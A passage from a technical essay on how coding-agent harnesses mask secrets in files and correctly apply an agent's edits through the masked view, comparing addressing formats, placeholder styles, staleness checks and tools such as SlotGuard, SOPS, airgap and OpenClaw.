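Suppose a key takes up lines 3 to 30 of a file, and the view folds it into line 3. Line 4 of the view is then line 31 of the file, and every later line is off by 27. If the agent asks to replace line 10 of the view, it means line 37 of the file. A harness that uses the number 10 in the real file overwrites a line in the middle of the key instead. The markers at the start and end of the key are still there, so the mask folds the damaged key into the same single line. The agent rereads the file, finds the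 setting it meant to change unchanged, and may well try again.

A line map solves this as the byte map does, by adding 27 to any line number after 3. It is simpler to print the source's own line numbers in the view, so that line 31 follows line 3. The agent then sends numbers that need no translation. It also learns how many lines the key has, but this is seldom worth hiding.

### Four ways to name a place

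**Offsets** are compact, but the harness cannot detect a wrong one. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) gives a raw byte offset as an example of an instruction with no content to check against, and recommends that designers discourage such instructions. Placeholders don't cause problems for offsets as long as the harness has a span map and the edit doesn't overlap the hidden value.

**Line numbers** are easier for a model to use because the view can print them. But they are just as hard to check, and the agent must supply the whole line to replace it. If it adds a comment to line 2 by sending `DB_PASS=[HIDDEN] # rotate in May`, the edit raises no error, and the harness writes `[HIDDEN]` into the file unless it restores the real password, `hunter2`.

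Some developers keep line numbers anyway. According to a comment in atomcode_core's *edit.rs*, the editing code of another agent, failed matches led to sessions of 14 turns when the tool accepted only quoted text. If the end of the new text repeats the lines just after the line range being replaced, the tool silently extends the range to cover them. This prevents accidental duplicates, but it can delete a line that the agent meant to keep.

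**Exact old text** is how Anthropic's text editor tool finds the text to replace. It uses line numbers only for insertions and for choosing which lines to view. The old text must match exactly one place, and Anthropic tells developers in its guide to return an error if there are no matches or several. Quoting `PORT=8080` works in both the view and the source. A quotation that includes `[HIDDEN]` exists only in the view, so the harness has to search there and use the span map to find the matching place in the source. The new text may then also contain the placeholder, and the quotation needs enough context to tell identical placeholders apart.

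Many harnesses accept a looser match when they can't find the exact text, which is dangerous when the agent sees a masked file. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a tool that tries nine kinds of match in turn. One of them looks for the first and last lines of the quotation and accepts a rough match in between, with a similarity threshold of 0.3 when there are several candidates. Suppose an agent using such a tool sees a masked view and, to change the port, quotes all four lines of the file with the café comment. The first and last lines match the source exactly, and the two masked lines score about 0.54 against the real ones on the tool's similarity measure, so the match succeeds. The tool then replaces all four lines with the agent's text, overwriting both credentials with the word `[HIDDEN]`. A strict search would have returned an error and left the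 file unchanged.

**Lines tagged with short hashes** let the agent identify a line without quoting it. A hash is a fingerprint computed from text, and almost any change to the text changes it. A tool built by antirez, the creator of Redis, shows each line with its number and a four-character checksum, as in `10:Q8fA int count = 10;`. The agent sends the number, the tag and the new line, and the edit fails if the tag no longer matches. This uses fewer tokens than repeating the old text, and the model can't miscopy a space or a special character from it. The agent can refer to the password line without quoting its placeholder, but if it replaces that line, the new text has the same problem as with plain line numbers.

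### How well the formats work

Althoubi measured what happens to an edit when the file changes before the edit is applied. He prepared 640 edits to 224 real Python files, specified the correct result of each in advance, and wrote the edits in several formats. He then changed the indentation or inserted or deleted lines above the target. In some cases the tool reported an error or made no change.

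| How the edit names its place | Correct result | Wrong result with no error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact old text | 17.6% | 0% |
| Old text, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Old text, approximate match | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line range | 0% | 99.1% |

Unified diffs can fail safely too, because the patching program checks the unchanged lines they include. Getting zero silent errors also depends on refusing ambiguous matches. When Althoubi let the tool take the first of several matches, silent errors with old text rose to about 2%. With approximate matching, 39% of edits that changed several places at once went silently wrong. Althoubi's own stricter tool made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it completed only 51% of the single-place edits to disturbed files, compared with 98% for approximate matching.

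These disturbances were artificial, and the study doesn't measure how often files shift during real work. But a folded private key shifts every later line on every read, even when nobody else edits the file. In that view, the line-range row describes the normal case unless the harness translates the line numbers.

Some formats are also harder for models to write. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each format in turn and tested it on five sets of coding tasks. On average, the model solved 14% to 38% of tasks with diffs that the patching program located only by line number. With diffs located by their text, it solved 46% with minimal context and 54% with at least three lines of context. It solved 57% by rewriting the whole file. Numbering the lines of the input helped but didn't close the gap.

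Results for larger models also favour quoted text, though the tests are getting old. *Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, October 2025) asked models to express 1,000 real code changes as edits. GPT-4.1 got 95% exactly right with search-and-replace and 81% with unified diffs. The much smaller GPT-4.1 nano did better with unified diffs, getting 50% right compared with 7% for search-and-replace. Even an accurate quotation can be ambiguous. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) generated 97 edits mechanically from known answers, and 11 of the search-and-replace versions failed because the quoted text occurred more than once. None of the unified diffs failed, but they used over 40% more tokens.

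The evidence on tagged lines is mixed. In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (2026), Can Bölük gave 16 models 180 bug-fixing tasks based on the React codebase. Tagged lines matched or beat exact old text for most models. Grok Code Fast 1 rose from 6.7% to 68.3%, but the lower score was with a patch format designed for OpenAI's models, not with exact old text. In *Hashline vs Replace*, the developer nwyin repeated the comparison with three models and three programming languages. Gemini 3 Flash scored 95% with old text and 70% with tagged lines in Python, but 80% and 85% in TypeScript. Each language had only 20 tasks, so neither difference is strong evidence.

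In Nwyin's list of failures, about 8 of 20 failed edits that quoted old text included line numbers that the view had added. The models had copied the numbers from the view, so the tool couldn't find the quoted text in the real file. Quoting a placeholder causes the same failure, which is a good reason for the tool to search the view first. All of these tests used code without masked values, so they don't show how often a model would quote a placeholder.

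The agent can also name a function or class and leave the harness to find its text. *CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 500 real software issues. GPT-5's failed edits fell from 0.85 to 0.10 per task, but those of the smaller GPT-5-nano rose from 0.91 to 1.09, although it solved more of the tasks. In Althoubi's tests, edits addressed by function name hit another function of the same name 12.7% of the time, even when the file hadn't changed.

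### When the file has changed since the agent read it

A view goes stale when the source changes after the agent has read it, for example because the user saves the file in an editor or another agent edits it. The usual protection is compare-and-set, a write that succeeds only if the target still holds what the writer expected. As antirez points out, an edit that quotes the old text already makes this check, but only for the quoted part. So if a colleague changes the database password while the agent is replacing `PORT=8080`, the edit still succeeds, which is usually the desired result.

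A stricter harness, described in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), refuses to modify an existing file if the agent has never read it, has read only part of it, or has read a version that someone has since changed. After a successful edit, the harness records the new content, so the agent can continue without rereading the file. OpenCode's description of its edit tool includes a similar rule, that the tool returns an error if the agent hasn't read the file, but *Harness Engineering* found nothing in the tool's source that tracks reads.

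The check can also cover other files. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes STORM, a system for several agents working in one folder. Each file has a version number that goes up with every write. STORM rejects a write if any file the agent has read, including the target, has changed since the agent read it. On a set of programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents using STORM passed an average of 82.5% of the tests per project, compared with 63.8% when each agent worked on a separate copy and merged at the end. The agents using STORM also saw each other's work as they went, so the check alone may not explain the gain.

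When STORM rejects a write, it sends the agent the file's current content and a diff of what changed. In a harness that masks secrets, both would have to go through `get` first. Similarly, if a match fails after the agent has read a compressed view, lean_ctx sends the full text of the file, or the first and last 150 lines if the file is long. This is sensible when the view was compressed only to save tokens, but the recovery function does no redaction. If it were copied into a masking harness, an agent could read the secrets by making an edit that fails.

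A merge can avoid some rejections. *Aegis OS* (2026), which gives each coding agent a private copy of the workspace, compares three versions of a file: the one the agent started from, the user's current one and the agent's edited one. If the user's file hasn't changed, the system stages the agent's version to replace it. Otherwise it merges the two sets of changes, and if they conflict, it stops and reports the conflicting lines. A masking harness could merge three views the same way, but it would then have to write the merged view back through put, taking the hidden values from the user's current source.

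The timing of a check also matters. lean_ctx records the file's size, modification time and hash at the start of an edit, reads the file again just before writing, and stops if anything differs. This catches only changes made during the edit. Detecting changes since the agent's last read requires the caller to supply the expected hash, size or modification time, all of which are optional. Even then, another program could save the file after lean_ctx writes its temporary file but before it renames that file over the original.

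Comparing size and modification time is faster than hashing, but less reliable. According to comments in atomcode_core, some file systems record time coarsely, so a file changed in the same tick as a read keeps the same modification time. If the change also leaves the size the same, as changing 8080 to 9090 does, the check misses it. Aegis OS uses size and time to decide which files an agent has edited. A missed change there is fairly harmless because it just doesn't reach the user's files, but in a check for stale views it means that the agent overwrites someone else's work. Comparing commits is no substitute, because two agents can start from the same commit and have different unsaved changes (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026).

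### Hashing the view or the source

With a masked file, the harness could hash either the view or the source. Suppose it hashes the view, and while the agent is working, a colleague changes the password from `hunter2` to `swordfish`. The view stays the same, so the check passes. But the new password is two bytes longer, so the port is now at bytes 38–42 in the source. If the harness uses its saved span map, it writes `9090` at 36–40 and produces `POR909080`. If it restores hidden values from a saved copy, it brings back the old password.

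A hash of the source file shows whether the file has changed since the agent's view of it was made. *StagedWorkspace* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) makes searchable copies of spreadsheets, PDFs and other documents, stores the source file's path and hash with each copy, and labels the copy stale as soon as the file's hash differs.

The harness doesn't need to reject every edit after such a change, because the agent chose its edit from the view alone and the view hasn't changed. It can first compare hashes of the source and, if they differ, compute a new view and span map. If the new view matches the one the agent saw, the harness can apply the edit using the new map. In the example, the shift before the port is now 1, and 39 − 1 = 38, which is correct. If the view has changed too, the harness should reject the edit or attempt a merge.

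Edits that touch a placeholder need the stricter rule. If the user asked the agent to delete an old password and a colleague has just replaced it, the view looks the same, but the edit would delete the new password.

The source hash should also stay inside the harness. Anyone who has the hash and knows the rest of the file can test guesses at the password on their own computer. Line tags carry the same risk if the harness computes them from the source. A four-character tag drawn from 64 characters has about 16.8 million possible values, so the tag on the `DB_PASS` line would usually rule out every wrong entry in a list of a million common passwords. Tags computed from the masked line reveal nothing about the password, and the harness can still compare the source hash before it writes.

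## What the agent sees in place of a hidden value

A span map records where each placeholder stands, but the harness also has to decide what text to put there. The example has used `[HIDDEN]` for every secret so far. Here are five ways to show the password line:

```
Fixed mask       DB_PASS=[HIDDEN]
Numbered label   DB_PASS=[PASSWORD_1]
Surrogate        DB_PASS=k9tfw2m
Ciphertext       DB_PASS=ENC[AES256_GCM,data:...,iv:...,tag:...]
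Reference        DB_PASS=${PROD_DB_PASS}
```

A surrogate is a placeholder that looks like a real value of the same kind. A ciphertext is the encrypted value, and a reference is a name that a program replaces with the value when it runs. The mask, the label and the surrogate exist only in the view, so `put` has to turn them back into `hunter2`. The ciphertext and the reference are already in the source, so the agent can edit the file directly.

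| | Different for each secret? | What recovers the value | Valid in the file's syntax? | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mask | No | Its position or field name | Often | Only that something is hidden |
| Numbered label | Yes | A table in the harness | Often | Type; equality, if equal secrets share a label |
| Surrogate | Yes, if the harness checks | A table or a key | Usually | Format and often length; equality, if the harness reuses it |
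| Ciphertext | Yes | The decryption key | Yes | Length |
| Reference | Yes, if the names differ | The program that reads the file | Yes, if that program expands references | The name; equality, if two fields share it |

The field names in this file already show which secret is a key and which is a password, so a label that repeats the type reveals little more. In a log or a long command, the label may be the only sign of the secret's type.

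Both the label and the restored value can cause syntax problems. `[HIDDEN]` is a legal value in the example file, but in YAML, a common format for configuration files, `password: [HIDDEN]` means a list with one item. Square brackets are reserved characters in web addresses, so an agent that inserts a label into a database address may encode it as `%5BPASSWORD_1%5D`, and a simple search for the label will miss it. If the real password contains a quotation mark and the agent moves it into a quoted JSON string, `put` must escape the mark when restoring the value or the file will no longer parse.

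### Masks and labels

A fixed mask is the same for every secret, so put has to use the position or field name to determine which secret belongs where. A unique label identifies its secret wherever the label appears. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model sees tokens such as [PERSON_1] or [PHONE_NUMBER_2] and the service maps them back if it needs to. VibeKit, which redacts the traffic of coding agents, shows an OpenAI key as `[OPENAI_API_KEY_REDACTED]`, without a number, so two such keys in one file would look the same.

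Unique labels also make it easier to apply edits that quote the old text. KeyClaw and VibeGuard (2026), proxies between the agent and the model provider, replace secrets with labels in each request and restore the real values in the model's replies. If the model's edit quotes `DB_PASS=[PASSWORD_1]` as the old text, the editing tool receives `DB_PASS=hunter2`, which matches the source exactly. The edit therefore doesn't need a span map, though an edit by offset still would.

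Some labels reveal part of the secret. In KeyClaw's example, an AWS secret key becomes `{{KEYCLAW_SECRET_wJalr_8b4f0f2d14a8b2c1}}`, where `wJalr` is the start of the real key. Revealing five of forty characters does little harm, but the same rule would turn `hunter2` into a label containing `hunte`. If the tool computes the code at the end of such a label from the secret alone, someone could test guesses against it, as with a hash of the source.

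*LLM-Redactor* (2026) gives every occurrence of the same value the same label. This helps an agent find every service that still uses an old password, but it also lets the provider learn if the test and production databases share a password.

All of this relies on the model copying placeholders accurately. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, tested this with two small models that wrote summaries and reply letters from redacted documents. Across 760 answers in UK English, the restoring program recovered at least 99% of the placeholders. In Russian it recovered only 94.6% of those for names, mainly because Russian names change their endings with grammatical case and the program produced wrong forms. API keys have no grammatical case, so the English result is the better guide for configuration files. Even so, losing one credential in a hundred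 would be too many for an editing tool, and writing summaries and letters is quite different from editing files.

Models sometimes alter a label slightly. An early version of Beskorovainyi's program failed to restore labels that had lost a bracket, but a later version accepts them. *PromptGraph* (2026) is stricter and restores a label only if it matches an entry in a private table and passes further checks, so altered or invented labels stay unresolved. The stricter rule suits file edits better, as long as the harness rejects any edit that contains an unresolved label and tells the agent why. Otherwise the label would overwrite the credential.

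### Surrogates

A harness can pick a surrogate at random and record it in a table, or compute it by encryption. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll, 2026) hides card and phone numbers with format-preserving encryption, which turns the digits into other digits and leaves the spaces and punctuation in place. Anyone with the key can reverse it without a table. For names, it uses a keyed hash to choose a surrogate from a list. A hash can't be reversed, so recovering the original names requires a table.

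Dates need more care because only 73,049 of the 100 million eight-digit strings are real dates between 1900 and 2099, so encrypting the digits would nearly always produce an impossible date. Elmahallawy and colleagues instead number the valid dates, encrypt the number and convert the result back into a date. Their system can also shift every date in a document by the same secret number of days, which normally keeps a certificate's start date before its expiry date.

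Restoring values without a table is risky in an edited file because every well-formed value decrypts to something. If the agent adds a made-up card number for a test, a put that decrypts every card number it finds will change that one too. With a table, put can identify which values the harness issued.

A surrogate also has to differ from all other text in the view. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a privacy tool for chat that keeps a list of the surrogates it has used so that no two secrets share one. An editing tool also has to check each surrogate against the rest of the file. If it replaces a four-digit PIN with 8080 in a file that also contains the port number 8080, a put that searches for 8080 will write the PIN over the port number.

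If surrogates are the same length as the originals, an offset in the view also works in the source without adjustment. In the example, the port is at position 36 in the view and in the source if both credentials keep their length. However, the provider then learns how long the password is.

### SlotGuard

Xia and Park's SlotGuard uses labels for paths, email addresses, host names and branch names, which can identify a person or a project, and surrogates for credentials. It runs on the user's machine and keeps a separate slot table for each session, which pairs each real value with its stand-in.

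To identify a labelled value v in a session with secret key k, SlotGuard computes:

```
identifier = HMAC_k( type of v ‖ v )
```

HMAC is a hash that depends on a secret key, and ‖ joins two strings. The key changes each session, so a path keeps the same identifier within a session and gets a new one in the next. The provider doesn't have the key, so it can't test guesses about the path by hashing them.

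SlotGuard keeps the parts of a path that help an agent do its work. In Xia and Park's example, `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` becomes `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`. The numbers here replace the keyed identifiers for readability. The agent can still see that the file is a PDF in the legal folder.

SlotGuard replaces a credential with a random value that shares certain features with the original, such as its length, prefix and character set. If it keeps the length of `hunter2` and uses lower-case letters and digits, there are 36^7, or about 78 billion, equally likely surrogates. Under ideal random sampling, the surrogate reveals nothing about the password beyond the features that SlotGuard kept.

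A secret can also appear in pieces, as when one command prints half of a key and a later one prints the rest. SlotGuard therefore keeps what Xia and Park call a semantic entity graph, which links each protected value to its fragments, embedded copies and simple derived forms. They describe it as an early implementation that relies on keywords and patterns.

When the model calls a tool, SlotGuard restores the value behind a label only if the label is in the slot table, has the expected type and points to a permitted location. It fills in a real credential only where a local tool call needs one, and keeps it out of the transcript sent to the provider. If a string looks like a credential but isn't in the table, SlotGuard treats it as ordinary text.

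Xia and Park tested four models on 200 tasks. In the version with generic redaction, a bare word such as PATH or API_KEY replaced each value. The typed labels followed VibeGuard's rules and combined a category with a hash. The share of tasks completed was:

| Model | Unredacted | Generic redaction | Typed labels | SlotGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 2.5% | 38.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 98.0% |
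| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 2.5% | 21.5% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.5% | 2.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |

Generic redaction was bound to score poorly because nothing can turn the word PATH back into a particular file. The low scores for typed labels are more informative because a program could turn those labels back into the original values. Xia and Park attribute SlotGuard's higher scores to the structure it preserves, such as folders, file extensions and the format of credentials.

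Most of the evidence concerns paths. A further test asked models to pick the right file path in 160 items derived from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work. Models scored 26.9% to 36.9% with typed labels, 87.5% to 95% with SlotGuard and 90% to 95% with unredacted text. None of those items involved a credential. Only a small test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model measured the effect of credential surrogates separately. The full system completed 10 of 12 tasks with surrogates and 6 without them. So there is good evidence for keeping the shape of a path, but very little evidence that a fake password helps an agent more than a label does.

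The choice between them made no difference to secrecy either. Xia and Park planted 852 credentials in 200 sessions, and 23.5% leaked whether the system used typed labels alone or surrogates alone. The full system leaked none. The leaks came from credentials that appeared in separate pieces. Each session contained one, and all 200 leaked unless the entity graph connected the pieces.

SlotGuard also rewrote 9,229 paths, hiding all 20,814 characters marked as sensitive, and restored every path correctly. It rejected all 64 attempts to misuse its labels in one test. In another, it handled 23 of 24 awkward inputs, failing only to reject `/root/.ssh/id_rsa`, a common location for an administrator's private key. Rewriting one turn of an agent's transcript takes only about 14 microseconds.

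A system like this protects only the values it detects. On 30 test filenames, SlotGuard's rules alone found 40% of the sensitive ones. With a small local model added, it found all of them but also raised some false alarms. Its surrogates also don't always fit their surroundings. Between 83.3% and 100% of them parsed correctly, depending on the type of value.

The tests used synthetic or replayed tasks, and no capable attacker tried to work out the hidden values from context. Stronger models have since replaced all four models, and they may cope better with labels. More importantly here, the round trips tested whether a path label turned back into the right path, but Xia and Park did not compare a file's bytes before and after an agent edited it. They list a process, an environment variable, a request field and a connection string as places where SlotGuard fills in a real credential, but they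 do not list an edited file.

### When a label or a surrogate misleads

An agent can see that a label isn't a real value, and it may conclude that the real value is missing. For example, an agent asked why a service can't log in might read `DB_PASS=[PASSWORD_1]` and report that nobody has filled in the password. Xia and Park give this as a reason for using surrogates.

A less obvious risk of surrogates is that a model can mistake them for facts. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) found that models often did this and based wrong answers on the invented values, especially when the task depended on health information. The same could happen with a password. Suppose the real password contains a `#`, and the program reading the file treats everything after that character as a comment. The login then fails, but the surrogate has no `#`, so the agent sees nothing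 wrong with the line. A label would at least show the agent that it can't inspect the value.

Studies of ordinary text don't settle whether surrogates or type labels work better. Jathanna compared 1,123 chat queries with their redacted versions and found a similarity of 94.85% with surrogates and 81.59% with type labels. But this similarity measures how much the query changed, and a bracketed label is bound to look less like the original than an invented name. *The Text Beside the Image* (2026) found that surrogates were much better when another program had to recognise names in the text, largely because that program never counts [PERSON] as a name. On a task that used whole documents, surrogates lowered the score by 0.072 and labels by 0.038.

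Jathanna also asked a model to recover the original values. The model recovered 3 of 196 from text with labels and none from text with surrogates. The three were a person's name and two places, which are easier to guess from context than a random API key, so we can infer little about credentials from this small difference.

The strongest argument for labels is that they make a failed restoration easy to notice. If the harness restarts and loses its table of real values, and the agent then saves the whole file, the password line will read `DB_PASS=[PASSWORD_1]`. Anyone reviewing the change will notice it, and the harness can refuse to save any text that looks like a label. With surrogates, the line will read `DB_PASS=k9tfw2m`. The file parses and the password looks plausible, so the error may go unnoticed until a login fails in production.

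SlotGuard's rule for unknown strings would not catch this, because once the table is gone, an old surrogate looks just like a new password. The rule is still sensible, since a user may well supply a new password that the harness has to save. Deleting the table on purpose also makes old surrogates unrecognizable. Elmahallawy and colleagues erase their table and discard the keys when a session ends. This is good for privacy, but it means nobody can trace a surrogate left in a file back to the original.

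Approximate restoration can also change the wrong text. If a model shortens the surrogate "Ashley Wise" to "Ashley", Jathanna's program can restore the matching part of the real name. It does this only when it can't find the full surrogate in the reply, because otherwise it might also change "Ashley County" elsewhere. In a chat, such a mistake produces an odd sentence, but in a configuration file it can change a setting that the agent never meant to edit.

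For a simple edit such as changing the port, a unique label without special characters, such as `HIDDEN_PASSWORD_1`, probably works best. It is valid in most configuration formats, and nobody would mistake it for a real password. Surrogates are more useful when the agent has to build a command or a connection string that a strict parser will check. The harness should then compare every save with its table and keep the table for as long as a surrogate might still exist.

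### Encrypted values with readable names

The harness has nothing to restore if the file on disk is already safe to show. SOPS (2026), an editor for encrypted files, encrypts the values in a file and leaves the field names readable. It supports YAML, JSON, INI and the format of the example file. An agent can read the encrypted file directly, and if it copies the password line into a README, the password stays encrypted.

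According to SOPS's *References*, the program encrypts each value with its own random starting value, so two equal passwords look different. The agent can still see how long each one is, because the encryption (AES in GCM mode) produces output the same length as its input. SOPS also ties each ciphertext to its field name. If an agent swapped the encrypted API key and password, decryption would fail, whereas a swap behind the `[HIDDEN]` mask would go unnoticed. Renaming `DB_PASS` to `DATABASE_PASSWORD` in a text editor also makes decryption fail, although the password hasn't changed. A check code covering all the values in the file lets SOPS detect a deleted value.

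These checks get in the way of the simplest edit. By default, SOPS encrypts the port along with everything else. A user can choose to leave it readable, but the check code still covers it, so changing 8080 to 9090 in an ordinary editor makes the integrity check fail. One solution is an option that limits the check code to encrypted values. Another is to make the change through the program itself, which for a YAML or JSON file looks like this:

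```
sops set config.yaml '["PORT"]' '9090'
```

The same command can read the new value from a file, so a user could supply a new database password without the agent seeing it. Under the lens laws, an agent cannot set a new password through a masked view, and reading the value from a file also solves that problem.

The protection disappears if the agent can use the decryption key. An agent running under the user's account may be able to print the whole file with `sops decrypt`. Even `git diff`, which shows recent changes to a project, will print the secrets if the user has followed SOPS's instructions for readable diffs.

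### References stored in the file

A reference keeps the secret out of the file. When the line reads `DB_PASS=${PROD_DB_PASS}`, the harness has nothing to mask or restore, and the provider learns the variable's name but nothing about its value. The program that reads the file must expand references; otherwise it will try to log in with the literal text `${PROD_DB_PASS}`.

OpenClaw's *SecretRef contract and provider config* sets out the rules for one such design. OpenClaw is an agent that can send and receive messages through services such as Discord and Telegram. Its settings can contain either the short form `"${OPENAI_API_KEY}"` or a longer entry that points to an environment variable, a file, an external command or OpenClaw's own store. Environment variable names must start with a capital letter and contain only capitals, digits and underscores, so the program catches some typing errors.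 If the variable is missing or empty, OpenClaw reports a failure and doesn't fall back on another credential.

References create a new risk because an agent that can edit a reference can point a service at a different secret without reading either secret. OpenClaw lets users limit this risk with a list of permitted variable names.

*Secrets runtime model* explains that when OpenClaw uses a reference to a model provider's key, most of its own code handles only a stand-in. The stand-in begins with `oc-sent-v2.` and ends with `.end`, with encrypted text in between. In most cases the program inserts the real key just before a request leaves, and it refuses to send a request that contains a stand-in it doesn't recognise, whereas a stray surrogate would be sent as if it were a real key.

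secretsh applies the same idea to commands. An agent writes `{{NINJA_API_KEY}}`, and the tool fills in the value only for the program that the command starts. If the value then appears in the program's output, the agent sees `[REDACTED_NINJA_API_KEY]`. If the agent uses a name that doesn't exist, the error message lists the names that do, which gives it what it needs to correct the command without revealing a value.

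Neither tool protects secrets that are still in readable files. secretsh states that it does not protect the file that stores the keys or redact files that a command writes. OpenClaw warns that an agent can still read any plaintext credential it can reach, and tells users to remove old copies from their settings and `.env` files before they consider the move to references complete. A program can later undo that work if it loads the settings, replaces the references with the real values and saves the result to disk.

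## Edits that could mean more than one change to the file

When an agent saves an edited view, `put` has to match each placeholder to a hidden value, and sometimes the edited text isn't enough to determine the match. An edit is ambiguous when more than one new version of the source would produce the same edited view.

Even the port edit is technically ambiguous, because the edited view would look the same with any pair of credentials in the file, but no user would object to a `put` that keeps the old pair. An edit is difficult when the user could plausibly have meant any of two or more changes to the file.

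### Ordinary edits with two explanations

Suppose the agent returns this view of the example file:

```
API_KEY=[HIDDEN]
DATABASE_PASSWORD=[HIDDEN]
PORT=8080
```

The agent would write the same text for either of two changes. It may have renamed `DB_PASS`, in which case the second line should now hold `hunter2`. Or it may have removed an obsolete setting and added a new one, with the mask as a placeholder for the user to fill in.

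Swapping two hidden values is worse. Suppose somebody stored the two credentials under each other's names, and the user asks the agent to exchange them. Exchanging the two identical placeholders doesn't change the text, so GetPut requires `put` to leave the file alone. The agent could exchange the names instead, writing `DB_PASS=[HIDDEN]` first and `API_KEY=[HIDDEN]` second, but it would make the same edit just to reorder the lines. The database password becomes `s3cr3t` if the edit is read as a swap, and remains `hunter2` if it is read as a reordering.

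An agent can also copy a placeholder, for example by adding `TEST_DB_PASS=[HIDDEN]`. The user may want the test database to share the main password, or may plan to supply a different one later. The mask alone doesn't show which password the new line stands for.

Deletions are even harder to interpret. If the `DB_PASS` line is missing from the edited view, the user may have wanted it removed, or the agent may have rewritten the whole file and left the line out by mistake. If the agent deletes only the placeholder, leaving `DB_PASS=`, it could mean that the password is empty or that it is unknown.

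Lists add a problem of their own, because their items often have no names. Take a second file, in YAML:

```
databases:
  - host: db1
    password: hunter2
  - host: db2
    password: swordfish
  - host: db3
    password: opensesame
```

The mask hides the three passwords, and the agent deletes the entry for `db1`, so `db2` and `db3` each move up one place. A `put` that fills in passwords by position gives `hunter2` to `db2` and `swordfish` to `db3`, and `opensesame` is lost from the file. The next read shows `db2` and `db3` with masked passwords, just as the agent wrote them.

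In this file the host names at least offer a clue. If the file were a bare list of three tokens, the agent would see three identical masks, and removing any one would leave the same text. No comparison of the texts could show which token to delete.

Unique labels resolve many of these cases. `DATABASE_PASSWORD=[PASSWORD_1]` clearly means the old password under a new name, and swapping two different labels visibly changes the text. Unique labels don't help when a line is missing, because the remaining text doesn't show why it is gone.

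### A merge that matches by name

airgap has to make these choices for `.env` files, which hold settings like those in the three-line example. It runs a coding agent on Linux behind a layer that intercepts file access in the working directory and the user's home directory. Every program the agent starts goes through the same layer. The project's README gives its status as "Working" and carries the heading "Written and maintained by AI". Its merge function is short enough to follow line by line, though one small tool is no guide to what most harnesses do.

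If the example file is called `.env`, the agent gets this view:

```
API_KEY="<redacted value>"
DB_PASS="<redacted value>"
PORT="<redacted value>"
```

The tool masks every value, including the port. When the agent saves the file, the merge reads the names and values from the old source and from the edited text. In outline, it then does the following:

```
for each name and value in the edited text:
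    if the value is the placeholder:
        if the old file has this name, use its old value
        otherwise, keep the placeholder as the value
    write name=value to the new file
```

An untouched placeholder is replaced with the old secret, a changed value goes into the file as the agent wrote it, and a new name gets a new line. The loop only covers names in the edited text, so if the agent removes a name, its line disappears from the file. Versions 0.1.2 and 0.1.4 use the same code for this.

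To change the port, the agent replaces the third value with 9090. The merge restores `s3cr3t` and `hunter2` and writes `PORT=9090`, as the user asked. But the next read shows `PORT="<redacted value>"` again, which breaks PutGet because the view no longer matches the one the agent saved. The agent can't tell whether the port is now 9090 or still 8080, and it may report a failure or try to make the change another way. The tool can't confirm the change to the agent, because the design adds nothing to the wrapped program's output.

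Now suppose the agent renames `DB_PASS` to `DATABASE_PASSWORD` and leaves the placeholder beside it. The old file has no `DATABASE_PASSWORD`, so the merge keeps the placeholder as a literal value. It also drops `DB_PASS`, because that name is missing from the edited text. The new source is:

```
API_KEY=s3cr3t
DATABASE_PASSWORD="<redacted value>"
PORT=8080
```

The file no longer contains `hunter2`, and the service will try to log in with `<redacted value>` as the password. This time the next read shows exactly what the agent wrote, so the edit satisfies PutGet. An agent that checks its work by rereading would therefore accept the rename that destroyed the password, even though the same check would make it doubt the successful port change.

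A comment in the airgap code shows that the developer considered the case of a placeholder under an unknown name, but classed it as an added key whose value happens to be the placeholder. The unit tests for this merge cover malformed text and values that the agent keeps, edits, adds or deletes, but not a renamed key. The project requires a merge to either succeed or return an error, and never to corrupt the original. Malformed text causes an error, but a renamed key passes because the text is well formed.

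The same loop handles the other edits. If the agent exchanges the two names, the loop restores each name's old value, so only the order of the lines changes. The agent therefore cannot exchange the credentials through this view. Adding `TEST_DB_PASS="<redacted value>"` saves the mask as the test password. Copying the whole file with `cp .env .env.test` saves the mask on every line, because the new file has no old values to restore. Writing `DB_PASS=` replaces `hunter2` with an empty string.

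A less obvious problem arises when a file sets the same name twice, as happens when somebody adds a new password and forgets to remove the old one:

```
DB_PASS=hunter2
DB_PASS=swordfish
```

The merge stores the old values in a table with one slot per name, so when a name appears twice, the later value replaces the earlier one. On saving, the merge writes `swordfish` on both lines even if the agent changed nothing, which breaks GetPut. Some programs use the first value they find and others use the last. For a program that uses the first, an edit to an unrelated setting would change the password.

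Version 0.1.4 also handles `.npmrc`, the settings file of npm, which installs JavaScript packages. It masks only the credentials in that file, so an agent can check the other settings. The merge restores a credential only if the text after the equals sign is exactly the placeholder. If the agent puts quotation marks around the placeholder, the merge treats the quoted placeholder as a new credential and saves it, quotation marks included.

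### A reserved string in structured settings

OpenClaw, the messaging agent whose settings can hold references to secrets, uses a different rule for unknown names. Its server used to return the full settings, including credentials, to any client that requested them. In the project's first fix, shown in a mirrored copy of change number 9858, the server replaced each value whose field name contained "token", "password", "secret" or "API key" with a reserved string, or sentinel, `__OPENCLAW_REDACTED__`. When a client sent the settings back, the server replaced each sentinel in those fields with the real value from the settings on disk.

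These settings are nested, so the server matched fields by following the same names down from the top. If the bot token of the Slack account `work` contained a sentinel, the server restored that account's old token. If somebody renamed the account to `office` and left the sentinel in place, the server found no old token under that name and rejected the entire write. This is safer than saving the sentinel, because the old settings survive and the client gets an error.

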